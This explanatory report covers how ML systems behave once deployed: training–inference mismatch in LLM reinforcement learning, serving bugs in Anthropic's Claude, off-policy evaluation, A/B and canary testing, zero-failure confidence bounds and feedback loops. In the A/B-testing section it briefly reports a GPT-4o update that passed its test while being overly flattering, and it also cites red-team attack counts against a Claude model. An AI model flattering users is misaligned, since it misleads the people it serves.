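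*Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured this imbalance in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. Tokens with a ratio above 1 accounted for 99.96 per cent of the variance in the weights. Mixture-of-experts models have more extreme gaps because a tiny numerical difference can send a token to a different sub-network, which changes everything computed afterwards.

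The zero-mismatch study built VeXact to find out whether the mismatch causes failures or merely accompanies them. VeXact is a generating program whose probabilities match the training program's exactly, because it uses the same model code and fixes the order of addition. On a model with 30 billion parameters, the run with an ordinary generating program improved until about step 280. Its training reward then fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its reward on separate test problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The run with VeXact reached 0.753 in training and 0.534 on the test problems. Because the generating program was the only difference between the runs, this is strong evidence that mismatch alone can ruin training.

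Many methods make several updates from each batch of answers and limit how far each token's probability can move from its old value. A developer can recompute the old value with the training program or use the value the generating program recorded. Neither choice solved the problem for a smaller model. With recomputed values, the training reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 within 650 steps, partly recovered, and later collapsed to almost zero. With recorded values, it fell to about 0.4 and stayed there. The reward remained around 0.93 with VeXact.

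Recording the right old value isn't enough, because the update still improves the model as the training program computes it, while users get the model as the generating program computes it. In a check on the first ten training steps, 17.3 per cent of token probabilities moved in the opposite direction to the one implied by the reward, compared with none with VeXact.

### Numerical fault or optimisation problem

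These results suggest fixing the arithmetic. In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue instead that mismatch is mainly a problem of optimisation, because its size depends on how training is going. When they trained a four-billion-parameter model, the mismatch grew sharply around step 300, just as accuracy on test problems collapsed. The updates had also become noisier. Cutting the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to a tenth of its usual value kept the mismatch small for much longer. A fixed rounding error would not depend on the learning rate in this way. They suspect that large, noisy updates push the weights into regions where small numerical differences have bigger effects.

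Their remedy is to lower the learning rate when training is likely to become unstable. In their runs, the average answer grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 early in training, well before the collapse. They proved that the error in the update is at most proportional to the square of the answer's length, so tripling the length can raise this limit ninefold. Their schedule waits for about 1.8 times as many steps as the surge took to appear, then halves the learning rate at regular intervals until it reaches a tenth of its starting value. This kept training stable on both models they tested. But the factor of 1.8 comes from trying a few settings on those same two models, so it may not suit others.

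Zhang and colleagues also tested remedies aimed at the mismatch itself. Switching from bfloat16 to float16, which keeps more digits, didn't prevent the collapse. Importance weighting only delayed it, except in a version that capped each token's weight. Adding the learning-rate schedule to that version raised accuracy further.

Yu and colleagues accept that exact weighting is too noisy, but they think the usual caps cut the wrong tokens. They separate the ratio into the training program's probability p for the token and a displacement ε, the difference between the two programs' log-odds:

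k = p + (1 − p) · exp(ε)

If exp(ε) is 3, the ratio is 2.8 for a token with p = 0.1, but only 1.02 for one with p = 0.99. A fixed cap on k therefore acts mostly on low-probability tokens, even though the two programs differ by similar amounts at every level of p. Yu and colleagues cap the displacement instead, which limits k to 1 + 2.3(1 − p). That limit is 3.07 for the token with p = 0.1 and 1.02 for the one with p = 0.99.

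They compared this method with others on three mixture-of-experts models. The table gives the average percentage accuracy on five maths benchmarks over three training runs.

| Remedy | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
| float16 numbers | 31.0 | 36.1 | 68.5 |
| Exact importance weights | 32.5 | 35.5 | 68.7 |
| Weights with a fixed cap | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
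| Dropping tokens with extreme ratios | 34.2 | 36.7 | 69.0 |
| Cap on the displacement | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |

The new cap came first on all three models, but its lead over the next-best method was under one point and partly within the variation between runs. A test with a much tighter fixed cap supports the analysis more strongly, and shows that which tokens a correction cuts can matter more than how many it cuts. The tighter cap cut about as many tokens as the new method, but average accuracy on Qwen1.5-MoE fell to 8.9 per cent, below the 28.9 per cent the model scored before any reinforcement learning.

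Developers can also filter whole answers, discarding those whose accumulated mismatch is too large. Combined with a cap on individual tokens, this came close to VeXact's results. But it discards answers that might have been useful, and without an exact match to compare against, developers have to find the thresholds by trial and error.

The two explanations are fairly compatible, since differences in arithmetic create the mismatch and training can then enlarge it. VeXact removes the arithmetic differences, and a lower learning rate limits how much the mismatch grows. Zhang and colleagues did not test exactly matched programs, so they haven't shown that training would collapse without the mismatch. If it did, the case for treating this as an optimisation problem would be much stronger. On the present evidence, matching the programs is the more reliable remedy, but it is slower, while a learning-rate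 schedule is very easy to try. Nearly all these experiments trained fairly small models on maths, so they are weak evidence about the largest training runs.

### Two serving incidents

Faults in the serving software can also affect users directly. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes bugs that lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and September 2025, although the models had not changed.

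A routing error sent some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long inputs. It began on 5 August and at first affected 0.8 per cent of the model's requests. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August made the error far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 per cent. About 30 per cent of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Some had many, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server.

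Another bug, introduced on 25 August, sometimes gave high probabilities to tokens that made no sense in context, so an answer in English might contain a Thai word. The remaining bug involved a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. Some parts of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they could give different results for which token was most likely, and the software sometimes dropped that token. Engineers had worked around this in December 2024. In August they fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a separate fault in the shortcut. That fault occurred only with certain batch sizes and settings, and switching on debugging tools could make it appear or disappear.

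Anthropic's evaluations missed the problems partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Rare faults also barely change an average score. If 0.8 per cent of requests are misrouted, and those requests fail 20 percentage points more often than usual, overall success falls by only 0.16 points. A test of 1,000 questions with 80 per cent accuracy has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so it would almost never detect that fall. Users' complaints were an early clue, but the bugs had different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The company does not say how many people were affected in total.

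A similar episode followed in spring 2026, and this time the faults were in the product built around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

- On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make answers faster. It reversed this on 7 April after users objected.
- On 26 March, it began deleting old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The software should have done this once, but a bug repeated it on every later turn, so Claude kept losing track of why it had taken earlier steps.
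- On 16 April, it told the model to write no more than 25 words between actions. A broader set of tests later showed a 3 per cent drop in performance, and the company removed the instruction on 20 April.

The deletion bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests, and use by the company's own staff. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change in how the program displayed reasoning hid it in most sessions. Anthropic again gives no count of affected users. Fortune (2026) reported that some had cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chip maker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

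### Checks that find the difference

The simplest protection is to use the same code to prepare inputs for training and live use. If one function counts a card's recent payments in both places, the two counts can't follow different rules. They can still differ if the function reads different data, for example if the training database includes later corrections that the live program never had.

Google's rules therefore advise saving the inputs the model receives in service and training on those. The fraud filter's next training set would then contain the counts that the live program produced, and a 0 wherever it found no account age. Training would match service, but the saved values can still be wrong, and a new input has no saved history. To find errors, the company can recompute the inputs for a sample of logged payments and compare each one with its logged value. Comparing only averages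 could miss a bug that swaps two customers' records.

To test the rest of the system, engineers replay the same stored inputs through the old and new versions and compare the outputs. They should first run one version twice, as Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty did, to measure how much its output varies by itself. They also need to try several input lengths and batch sizes, because a difference may appear only at some of them. In one of the pair's experiments, batching changed the scores in more than half of predictions for texts of 256 tokens, but in none for texts of 512.

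For language models, comparing probabilities token by token reveals more than comparing finished answers, because a probability can shift a lot without changing which token is most likely. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) uses this method to study variation between runs. Engineers feed the same text to both programs and record the log-probability gap at every position. They need to check the largest gaps as well as the average, because a few extreme tokens can cause most of the harm in training.

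Token-level comparison covers only the part of the system that computes probabilities. It would miss a bug in the later step that chooses a token, such as Anthropic's faulty shortcut, unless engineers also compared the chosen tokens. A routing error shows up only in tests that go through the live routing system. After the 2025 incident, Anthropic said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production servers. Catching the 2026 deletion bug would have required replaying a whole session, including an idle hour in the middle.

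## Estimating live performance from logs, trials and staged release

A company can't tell from a test score how a new version will do with real customers, even when the live software computes everything exactly as it did in training. It can estimate this from records of past use or by letting the new version handle some real cases. Teams usually start with the records because they are cheaper and put no customers at risk.

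### What old records leave out

A log records the outcome of the decision the system made, but not what would have happened under a different one. Suppose the payment company wants to know how a different blocking threshold would have performed last month. The records are enough if the new threshold is stricter, because it would have blocked some payments that the old one passed, and disputes have since shown which of those were fraudulent. If the new threshold is looser, it would have passed some payments that the old one blocked, and nobody knows how those would have turned out.

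Some systems don't have this problem. Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) point out in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* that engineers can test a new image classifier on old pictures, because the right label doesn't depend on what the old classifier answered. Recommenders do have the problem, because people can't click on items they were never shown. Que, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Reliable and Explainable Offline Evaluation in Top-K Recommendation*, measured the effect on two datasets that also include feedback on items users had not chosen for themselves. For videos, recommenders' scores on ordinary held-out records had a correlation of only 0.36 with their scores on the complete feedback. For clothes, the correlation on one measure was −0.78, so recommenders that scored higher on the held-out records were mostly worse.

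Comparing two options within the records can also mislead. Bottou and colleagues give the example of kidney stone treatments, where open surgery succeeded in 78 per cent of 350 patients and a less invasive treatment in 83 per cent of another 350. Yet surgery did better on both small stones (93 against 87 per cent) and large ones (73 against 69 per cent). Doctors had mostly given the less invasive treatment to patients with small stones, who are easier to cure. Splitting the patients by stone size corrects for this, but is possible only because the records include it. If doctors had assigned treatments at random, no hidden factor could have influenced the choice.

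### Reweighting old decisions

Logs are much more useful when a system makes some of its choices at random and records the probabilities. Suppose an old rule shows visitors option A in 90 per cent of sessions and option B in the rest. Over 1,000 sessions, A got 45 clicks in 900 sessions and B got 8 in 100. The company wants to know the click rate of a new rule that would show B 80 per cent of the time.

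Let x be what the system knows about a session, a the option it shows and r the result, 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. Write π_old(a | x) and π_new(a | x) for the probability that each rule shows a. The new rule's expected result is

V(new) = E[ Σₐ π_new(a | x) · E(r | x, a) ]

where the outer average runs over sessions. Multiplying and dividing each term by π_old(a | x) changes nothing, but it turns the sum into an average over what the old rule did:

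V(new) = E_old[ w · r ], with w = π_new(a | x) / π_old(a | x)

The company has a sample from the old rule, so it can estimate this as (1/n) Σ wᵢrᵢ. This method is called inverse propensity weighting, where the propensity is the probability the old rule gave to its choice. It is the basic tool of off-policy evaluation, which uses records made under an old decision rule to estimate how a new one would perform.

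| Option | Sessions | Clicks | Weight | Weighted clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 45 | 0.2 / 0.9 = 0.22 | 10 |
| B | 100 | 8 | 0.8 / 0.1 = 8 | 64 |

The weighted clicks add up to 74 in 1,000 sessions, an estimated click rate of 7.4 per cent. The old rule got 5.3 per cent.

That estimate depends heavily on eight people. One more click on B would raise it by 0.8 percentage points, while one more click on A would raise it by 0.02. Its variance is

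Var = (1/n) · ( E_old[ w²r² ] − V² )

and because the weights are squared, B supplies nearly all of it. The standard error comes to about 2.3 points, which gives a 95 per cent interval from roughly 3 to 12 per cent. Running the new rule live for 1,000 sessions would give a standard error of 0.8 points, so the company needs about seven times as many old sessions as live ones for the same precision.

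If the old rule had shown B in only 1 per cent of sessions, each click on B would have a weight of 80 and the standard error would be about 7 points, as large as the estimate. With ten sessions showing B, there is a 43 per cent chance of no clicks on B. If the old rule never showed B, the method would fail with no large weights to reveal the problem. The formula would count only A's clicks and return about 1 per cent, which treats B's click rate as zero.

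This problem is worse for agents because they take many steps, and the weight for a whole task is the product of the weights for its steps. If a new agent is 1.5 times as likely as the old one to take each of 20 recorded steps, the task's weight is about 3,300, so a few such tasks can largely determine the estimate.

The payment company could use the method to evaluate a looser threshold by letting through a random 1 per cent of the payments it would otherwise block. At the offline test's rates, this would cost about €180 in fraud per 100,000 payments. Each payment let through would represent 100 similar ones, so the company would need a lot of traffic to get a useful estimate.

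### Combining a prediction with the records

A doubly robust estimator reduces the dependence on large weights by starting from a prediction and using the records to correct it. Dudík, Langford and Li brought the idea to this kind of problem in 2011, and biostatisticians were already using it. Let q(x, a) be a model's prediction of the result when the system shows a. The estimate is

(1/n) Σᵢ [ Σₐ π_new(a | xᵢ) · q(xᵢ, a) + wᵢ · ( rᵢ − q(xᵢ, aᵢ) ) ]

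Suppose the model predicts a click rate of 5 per cent for A, which is right, and 6 per cent for B, which is too low. The predictions alone give an estimate of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 6 = 5.8 per cent. The model predicts 6 clicks from B's 100 sessions, but there were 8. The two extra clicks, each with a weight of 8, add 1.6 percentage points, which brings the estimate to 7.4 per cent again.

The two methods give different estimates when chance distorts the sample. If the old rule had happened to show B in only 88 sessions, with 7 clicks, and A in 912, with 46, inverse propensity weighting would give 6.6 per cent, even though the click rates have hardly changed. The doubly robust estimate would be 7.2 per cent. This method is called doubly robust because it is right on average if either the recorded probabilities or the predictions are right. The gain in precision depends on how well the model predicts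 the result, and is often small for something as erratic as a single click. If the old rule never tried an option, the records can't correct the model's prediction for it, so the estimate for that option depends entirely on the model.

### The test on Bing's advertisements

Bottou and colleagues tried these methods on Bing, Microsoft's search engine. An advertisement needed a minimum score to appear above the search results. For part of the traffic, the team multiplied this minimum by a random number that averaged 1 and fell between 0.52 and 1.74 on 95 per cent of pages. They then used 22 million result pages, collected over five weeks, to estimate the advertisements, clicks and revenue per page that other minimums would have produced.

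They then compared the estimates with results from a separate group of pages on which the minimum really was about 18 per cent lower, and the figures matched closely. The randomisation itself slightly increased the number of prominent advertisements but had no significant effect on clicks or revenue. They could also use the same records to answer questions nobody had thought of when the experiment began, such as the effect of raising the minimum only for certain searches.

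The team set extreme weights, those above a cut-off, to zero and calculated how much error this could cause. This gave two margins of error, one due to sample size and one due to the discarded cases. If the first is wide, more of the same data will help. A wide second margin means that the system hasn't tried the relevant settings often enough, so the engineers have to randomise differently. The second margin grew sharply outside the range of minimums that the experiment had explored.

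The agreement covers only immediate effects. Bing assigned each page view, rather than each person, to a group, so nobody saw the changed pages consistently enough to form new habits. The estimates also assumed that advertisers wouldn't react.

### A/B tests

In an A/B test, a company assigns users at random to the old version or the new one and compares the results over the same period. The groups can differ at the start only by chance, and a holiday or a news event affects both. The comparison requires no assumptions about old records or predictions, so companies treat these tests as the standard for deciding whether to release the new version.

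Trials are slow and use up traffic. A company needs about 31,000 users in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in click rate from 5 to 5.5 per cent, and about three million in each group for a rise from 5 to 5.05 per cent. Bottou and colleagues reported that a test of Bing's advertising system typically took a couple of months and required a complete working version of the change.

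A test that ends after a week or two also misses slower effects. Showing more advertisements raises a search engine's revenue at once, but it can teach people to ignore advertisements or drive them to another search engine. A looser filter at the payment company would look excellent in its first week, because honest customers would stop complaining immediately, while cardholders would dispute the extra frauds later.

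The comparison also works only if one user's treatment doesn't affect another's results. Advertisers in an auction compete for the same space, so a company can't put one in the old system and its rival in the new. Thieves cause a similar problem for the payment company. If half the cards get a stricter filter, a gang may concentrate on the other half. Fraud then falls in one group and rises in the other, so the new filter appears to produce a difference that will vanish when every card has it. Assigning whole countries or groups of shops to each version reduces this interference but leaves far fewer units to compare.

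Even an accurate test may measure the wrong thing. OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o, for example, did well in its A/B test but was overly flattering. A milder case appears in *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Gong, Liggett and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that suggests edits while a programmer types. One measure of the system's performance counts the suggested characters that programmers accept and keep, so longer suggestions can raise it without being better.

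Their tests also show how much depends on the software around a model. The new model alone increased the number of suggestions each user dismissed by 12 per cent. With four changes to how the editor requested and displayed suggestions, the same model reduced it by 10 per cent. This reduction is less certain than it appears. The team chose the winners from 24 candidates by their A/B results and reported those same results, which tends to exaggerate the effect. Each test also had 12 measures. If a change has no effect, 12 independent measures still have a 46 per cent chance of producing at least one "significant" result at the usual 5 per cent level. After a correction for the 12 measures, the faster display of suggestions was still significant but the fall in dismissals was not.

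### Whether offline scores predict A/B results

A/B tests are expensive, so teams want an offline score good enough to replace some of them. Many now use a language model to grade outputs, and defend the practice by showing that its grades agree with those of human graders. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, argues that teams should instead base release decisions on whether changes in the score have predicted changes in the live result across many similar past releases.

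A fairly accurate judge can get the direction of a change wrong. Suppose the share of good answers rises from 63 to 65 per cent. For the old version, the judge passes 90 per cent of good answers and 5 per cent of bad ones, giving a pass rate of 58.55 per cent. If the new version's style leads the judge to pass only 87 per cent of good answers, and it still passes 5 per cent of bad ones, the pass rate falls to 58.30 per cent. Grading more answers would not correct this error and would make the team more confident in the wrong conclusion.

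The Copilot team compared scores on its offline benchmarks with results from 20 full A/B tests. None of the correlations it reported was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, and some changed sign between the two phases of the project. One benchmark's score rose with the number of suggestions users saw, but also with the number they dismissed. These results are weak evidence that the benchmarks are useless, because each phase had only eight to ten usable tests and the live measurements were noisy. In an invented example from Schultzberg, offline changes explain 60 per cent of the variation in true live effects but, because of noise, only 24 per cent of the variation in measured effects.

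Schultzberg also tried the full procedure on 183 headline tests from the website Upworthy, where noise was a smaller problem. A language model's ratings explained about 2 per cent of the variation in clicks, and the procedure would have sent every headline to an A/B test. But the model was rating how informative a headline was, and headlines can attract clicks by withholding information. The result illustrates the risk of rating a quality that doesn't match the goal, but it provides little evidence about models that rate a relevant quality.

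The best-documented success comes from Meta, where Li, Nath and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether a user of a conversational assistant would return within six hours (*From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, 2026). They combined its score with three other features known before release, including whether the new model belonged to a higher or lower capability tier than the old one. They then fixed the formula and applied it to 113 comparisons from eight later experiments. The table gives F1, which combines the share of the method's predicted effects that were correct with the share of real effects it detected.

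| Models compared | Comparisons | Classifier alone | Full formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different tiers | 35 | 3.0% | 97.1% |
| Same tier | 78 | 63.0% | 66.7% |
| All | 113 | 34.3% | 81.1% |

The classifier alone predicted the wrong direction for 31 effects, and the full formula did so for none. But nearly all the improvement comes from comparisons between tiers, where knowing which model was in the higher tier corrected the classifier's errors. A team choosing between two versions of one model is usually comparing within a tier, where the gain over the classifier was too small to establish. Li and colleagues recommend using the method to decide which candidates to test first, and the evidence supports that use.

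Other researchers simulate the users. In *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, Hut and Masoero (2026) reran 67 of Amazon's past marketing tests, each with 1,000 simulated customers modelled on real participants. The simulation predicted the direction of the effect correctly in 70 per cent of tests. Always guessing that the new version wins would have been right in 57 per cent, and the real experiments are so noisy that repeating them would give the same direction only 69 per cent of the time. Hut and Masoero don't count the result as clear evidence of skill, because the 70 per cent figure has a standard error of six points and the simulated customers leaned towards positive answers. The simulation also greatly exaggerated the size of effects. Adjusting it to customers' real behaviour before each test removed most of that error in the 16 experiments where they tried it.

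In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026), a language model's raw responses to Upworthy headlines recovered only 39 per cent of the effect on people. Calibrating the responses against human data closed the gap, but for a new kind of change there are no human data to show that the calibration still holds.

*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) reports how well a judge picked the winners of 330 real web page tests from screenshots. The judge did poorly, a result that goes against the author's commercial interest because the firm, Squoosh, sells such predictions. Its agreement with the outcomes was 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and on the tests with statistically significant winners it could not be distinguished from chance. On 33 new cases where its panel of votes was unanimous, the judge was right 76 per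 cent of the time, but always choosing the new page would have been right 94 per cent of the time. A separate run covered 31 of these cases and the judge made the same choice in all of them, including on cases it had got wrong.

Some results are more encouraging. In *A/B Agent* (2026), a language model's overall scores for proposed strategies correlated at 0.67 with online results and separated good strategies from bad ones with an AUC of 0.87. As with the sepsis alerts, the AUC doesn't give the share of approved changes that would do harm. On the video data, Que and colleagues' judge had a correlation of 0.88 with complete feedback, compared with 0.36 for ordinary records. In *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs*, Bonin, Heuillet and Durand found that a judge's ranking of six recommenders changed less than off-policy estimates did when the definition of a good recommendation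 changed. Neither Que's study nor Bonin's compared the judge with a live test.

None of this work yet shows that teams can safely skip A/B tests for any broad class of changes. A team that releases a change on its score alone also never measures the live effect, so it cannot check whether skipping the test was safe. To fix this, Schultzberg proposes A/B testing a random share of the changes that would otherwise skip the test.

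### Shadow running and canary release

Before customers depend on a new version, a company can run it in shadow mode. The new version receives copies of live inputs and the company records its outputs, but only the old version's outputs take effect. Tuttle and colleagues tested the sepsis model this way in three hospitals. Shadow mode exposes crashes, slow responses and differences in how the live software prepares inputs, at no risk to customers as long as the new version can't send messages or move money.

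A shadow test, which runs the new system on live inputs without acting on its outputs, cannot show how people would respond to it. The payment company can see which payments a shadow filter would have blocked and learn from later disputes whether it would have been right, but it still has no outcomes for payments that the old filter blocked. With an agent, the shadow version soon runs out of real inputs. If the old agent issues a refund and the new one would have asked for a receipt, the customer's next message responds to the refund. From then on, engineers need simulated customers and tools to continue the test.

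A canary release limits how many people a bad version can hurt by giving the new version a small share of real traffic first and keeping a way to withdraw it. The company might start with 1 per cent, wait, and move to 5, 25 and then 100 per cent if nothing goes wrong. An A/B test instead measures how much better the new version is.

A small share of traffic reveals only frequent faults. Suppose the payment company handles 100,000 payments a day and sends 1,000 of them to the new filter, which should block about three. If a bug in handling missing account ages makes it block 50, engineers will know within hours. But those 1,000 payments contain only about two frauds, and disputes take weeks to arrive, so engineers can't tell from the same canary whether the filter misses 10 per cent of frauds or 20. The company has to make each stage long enough for the slowest signal it needs, or accept that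 full release will happen before that signal arrives.

Releasing a version first to staff or one small country limits the harm but tests a narrower range of operating conditions than the full release. Withdrawing the version doesn't reverse refunds or emails that an agent has already sent, so for agents the early stages should have tighter limits on actions as well as fewer users. Monitoring after release has to catch the faults that are too rare to show up in these stages.

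### How much a clean record proves

A trial that ends without a single failure invites the conclusion that the system is safe. How much it supports depends on its length. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So no failures in n independent trials bounds the failure rate at about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence, and 3,000 clean trials support a claim of at most 1 in 1,000. The confidence level means that a system with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse would produce so clean a record at most 5 per cent of the time. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the company would need some 4,700 trials to make the same claim.

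Small samples provide weak evidence. When the Copilot team surveyed people using its new model, none of the 25 who replied thought that suggestions had got worse. Even if those 25 had been a random sample, the 95 per cent upper bound would be 11.3 per cent, so as many as one user in nine might have thought so. The sample wasn't random, because people chose whether to reply and only about an eighth of those invited did.

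The rule means that showing a disaster is rare takes a very large number of trials. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied it to automated cars. Americans suffered about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that automated cars are no deadlier, a fleet would have to drive 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

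A fleet of 2,500 cars could cover the 275 million miles in six months, but the result would apply only to the software and roads in the trial, and developers rarely go that long without changing the software. Injuries are more common, at about 77 per 100 million miles, so under 4 million miles without an injury would support the corresponding claim about them. Using injuries as evidence about deaths assumes that cars that cause fewer injuries also cause fewer deaths. This assumption needs the same kind of checking as a team's assumption that a better offline score means better live performance.

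The bound doesn't hold against attackers because it covers only cases drawn from the same distribution as the trials. After 3,000 payments without a failure, the system may still fail on as many as one ordinary payment in 1,000, and a gang that learns how to trigger that failure can succeed almost every time without contradicting the trial. Trials made up of attacks have the same limit. Anthropic's September tests recorded no successful attack in 2,826 requests that Claude Fable 5.1 answered itself, which by the 3/n rule suggests a rate below about 1 in 940. That bound would hold only for independent attacks of the kind tested, and a real attacker can develop a new kind.

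Correlated failures break it by making the number of trials smaller than it looks. Suppose the 3,000 trials of an agent are 30 scenarios run 100 times each. If an agent that fails in a scenario fails in every run of it, the company really has 30 trials, and the bound is 10 per cent instead of 0.1. For partial correlation, a standard approximation is

Effective trials = n / ( 1 + (m − 1)ρ )

where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. With ρ at only 0.1, the 3,000 trials are worth about 275, and the bound is 1.1 per cent.

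In live use, failures are often correlated in time. If a faulty update or a broken data feed makes the filter fail on every payment for a day, then 3,000 clean payments in one day provide only one observation of how often such days occur. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the filter fails this way on fewer than 1 in 100 days, the company needs about 300 clean days, however many payments it handles in each.

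## How a deployed model changes the data it learns from

A deployed model can make its own test results outdated because it helps decide which items people see, which payments go through and which streets the police patrol. The next model then learns from the outcomes of those decisions. Some of these feedback loops settle on a good answer without intervention, but others never settle, or settle on a wrong answer that can't be detected from the logs.

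### A click model that retraining can't fix

A website that shows a list of results or recommendations needs to know how appealing each item is, but people click more on whatever is at the top. A common model therefore splits the chance of a click into two factors:

P(click) = F(position) × G(context, item)

F is the effect of the position, and G is the item's appeal in a given context, such as a type of search. The split is convenient because the site can simply sort items by appeal, highest first. Bottou used it to show how badly things can go when a model is slightly wrong. This model is wrong because position matters more in some contexts than in others.

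Suppose two items have true appeals of 0.12 and 0.10, and the model uses position effects of 0.7 for the top position and 0.3 for the lower one in every context. (Bottou said only that the estimates lie between the true values for two contexts.) In one context, the true effects are 0.6 and 0.4. When the better item is on top, people click on it 0.6 × 0.12 = 7.2 per cent of the time, so the retrained model estimates its appeal as 0.072 / 0.7 = 0.103. They click on the other item 0.4 × 0.10 = 4 per cent of the time, so its estimated appeal is 0.04 / 0.3 = 0.133. The site then puts the worse item on top because its estimated appeal is higher.

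| True position effects | Item on top | Estimated appeal, better item | Estimated appeal, worse item | Next order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | Better | 0.103 | 0.133 | Swapped |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | Worse | 0.160 | 0.086 | Swapped |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | Better | 0.137 | 0.067 | Same |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | Worse | 0.080 | 0.114 | Same |

In the first context, a site that retrains on its latest data swaps the order of the items forever. Training on all past data helps a little. The order still changes, but the better item is on top about 72 per cent of the time.

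In the second context, whichever item starts on top stays there. If that is the worse item, the site gets 10.4 clicks per 100 pages instead of 11.6, and collecting more of the same data doesn't help. The problem doesn't show up in the logs either, because as long as the order never changes, the model has one adjustable appeal for each click rate and so fits the data perfectly. Estimating separate position effects for each context would solve the problem, but the site can do that only if it sometimes shows the same item in both positions.

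### Stable models and optimal models

*Performative Prediction* treats such loops in general. Its central object is D(θ), the distribution of cases that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. This is the live distribution P(t, a, θ) with time and attackers held fixed, and it also covers people who change their behaviour to obtain a favourable decision. The basic version has no memory, so the same model always produces the same distribution. There are two ways for a model to be good:

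Stable model θ_S: minimises E[ ℓ(z; θ) ] over θ, with z drawn from D(θ_S)

Optimal model θ_O: minimises E[ ℓ(z; θ) ] over θ, with z drawn from D(θ)

A stable model is the best one for the data it produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. An optimal model has the lowest loss of all models when each is measured after the world has reacted to it. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that a company can check stability by retraining once, but it would have to know how the world would react to every alternative to confirm that a model is optimal.

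Whether repeated retraining reaches a stable model depends on three quantities:

- The sensitivity ε limits how far the data move when the model's parameters move by one unit. The distance between two distributions is the average distance one would have to shift the cases to turn one into the other.
- The smoothness β limits how much the slope of the loss changes when the data or the parameters change.
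- The strong convexity γ is the least curvature the loss can have. High curvature means that the loss rises steeply on either side of the best parameters.

If two models differ by one unit, their data differ by at most ε, which changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ. The models that retraining produces from these data differ by at most εβ/γ. When ε < γ/β, εβ/γ is below 1, so each round of retraining shrinks the difference by at least a constant factor, and the models converge to a single stable one. The paper also gives examples in which retraining never converges because one of the conditions fails.

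Suppose a video site predicts how many minutes people will spend on a video and promotes videos with high predictions. On average, people watch for 10 minutes plus ε minutes for every minute predicted. If the loss is the squared error, retraining gives

θ(next) = 10 + εθ

and γ/β is 1. With ε = 0.5 and a first prediction of 10, the predictions go 15, 17.5, 18.75 and so on towards 20, where the prediction comes true. With ε = 1.2, they go 22, 36.4, 53.7 and keep growing. Real viewers would run out of time before long, so the formula would stop holding, but by then the site would be promoting the video far more than its quality deserves.

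Feedback can also make a prediction less likely to come true. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes hospital models that predict which patients will soon be readmitted. A high prediction can lead to extra care that prevents the readmission. This corresponds to a negative ε in the formula. When ε is −0.5, the predictions run 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25 and so on, alternating above and below about 6.7 as they settle there.

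### When the stable model is not the best one

An example from *Performative Prediction*, with numbers added, shows how the two can differ. Half of all cases are type A and half are type B. Without predictions, 70 per cent of type A cases and 30 per cent of type B cases end in "yes". Publishing a model's prediction raises the true chance of "yes" by 2 percentage points for every 10 points the prediction is above 50 per cent, and lowers it by 2 points for every 10 points below.

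| Model | Prediction for type A | Actual share of "yes" | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained before release | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The stable model predicts exactly how often "yes" happens. The optimal model's predictions are exaggerated, but it has a lower loss because they make the outcomes less uncertain. A hospital that forecasts deaths would not want to lower its loss by changing the outcomes in this way.

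The gap can be much larger. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the only stable model can be the worst model available, even though retraining converges to it. In an invented example, a video site promotes a genre at some level θ between 0 and 1. Promotion costs θ²/2 and earns θz, where z is the audience size, so the loss is θ²/2 − zθ. The audience size depends on the promotion level, with z = 0.8θ. For any given audience, the best level is θ = z, so each retraining multiplies the level by 0.8, and the audience shrinks with it. Both approach zero, where the loss is 0, whereas full promotion would have given a loss of −0.3.

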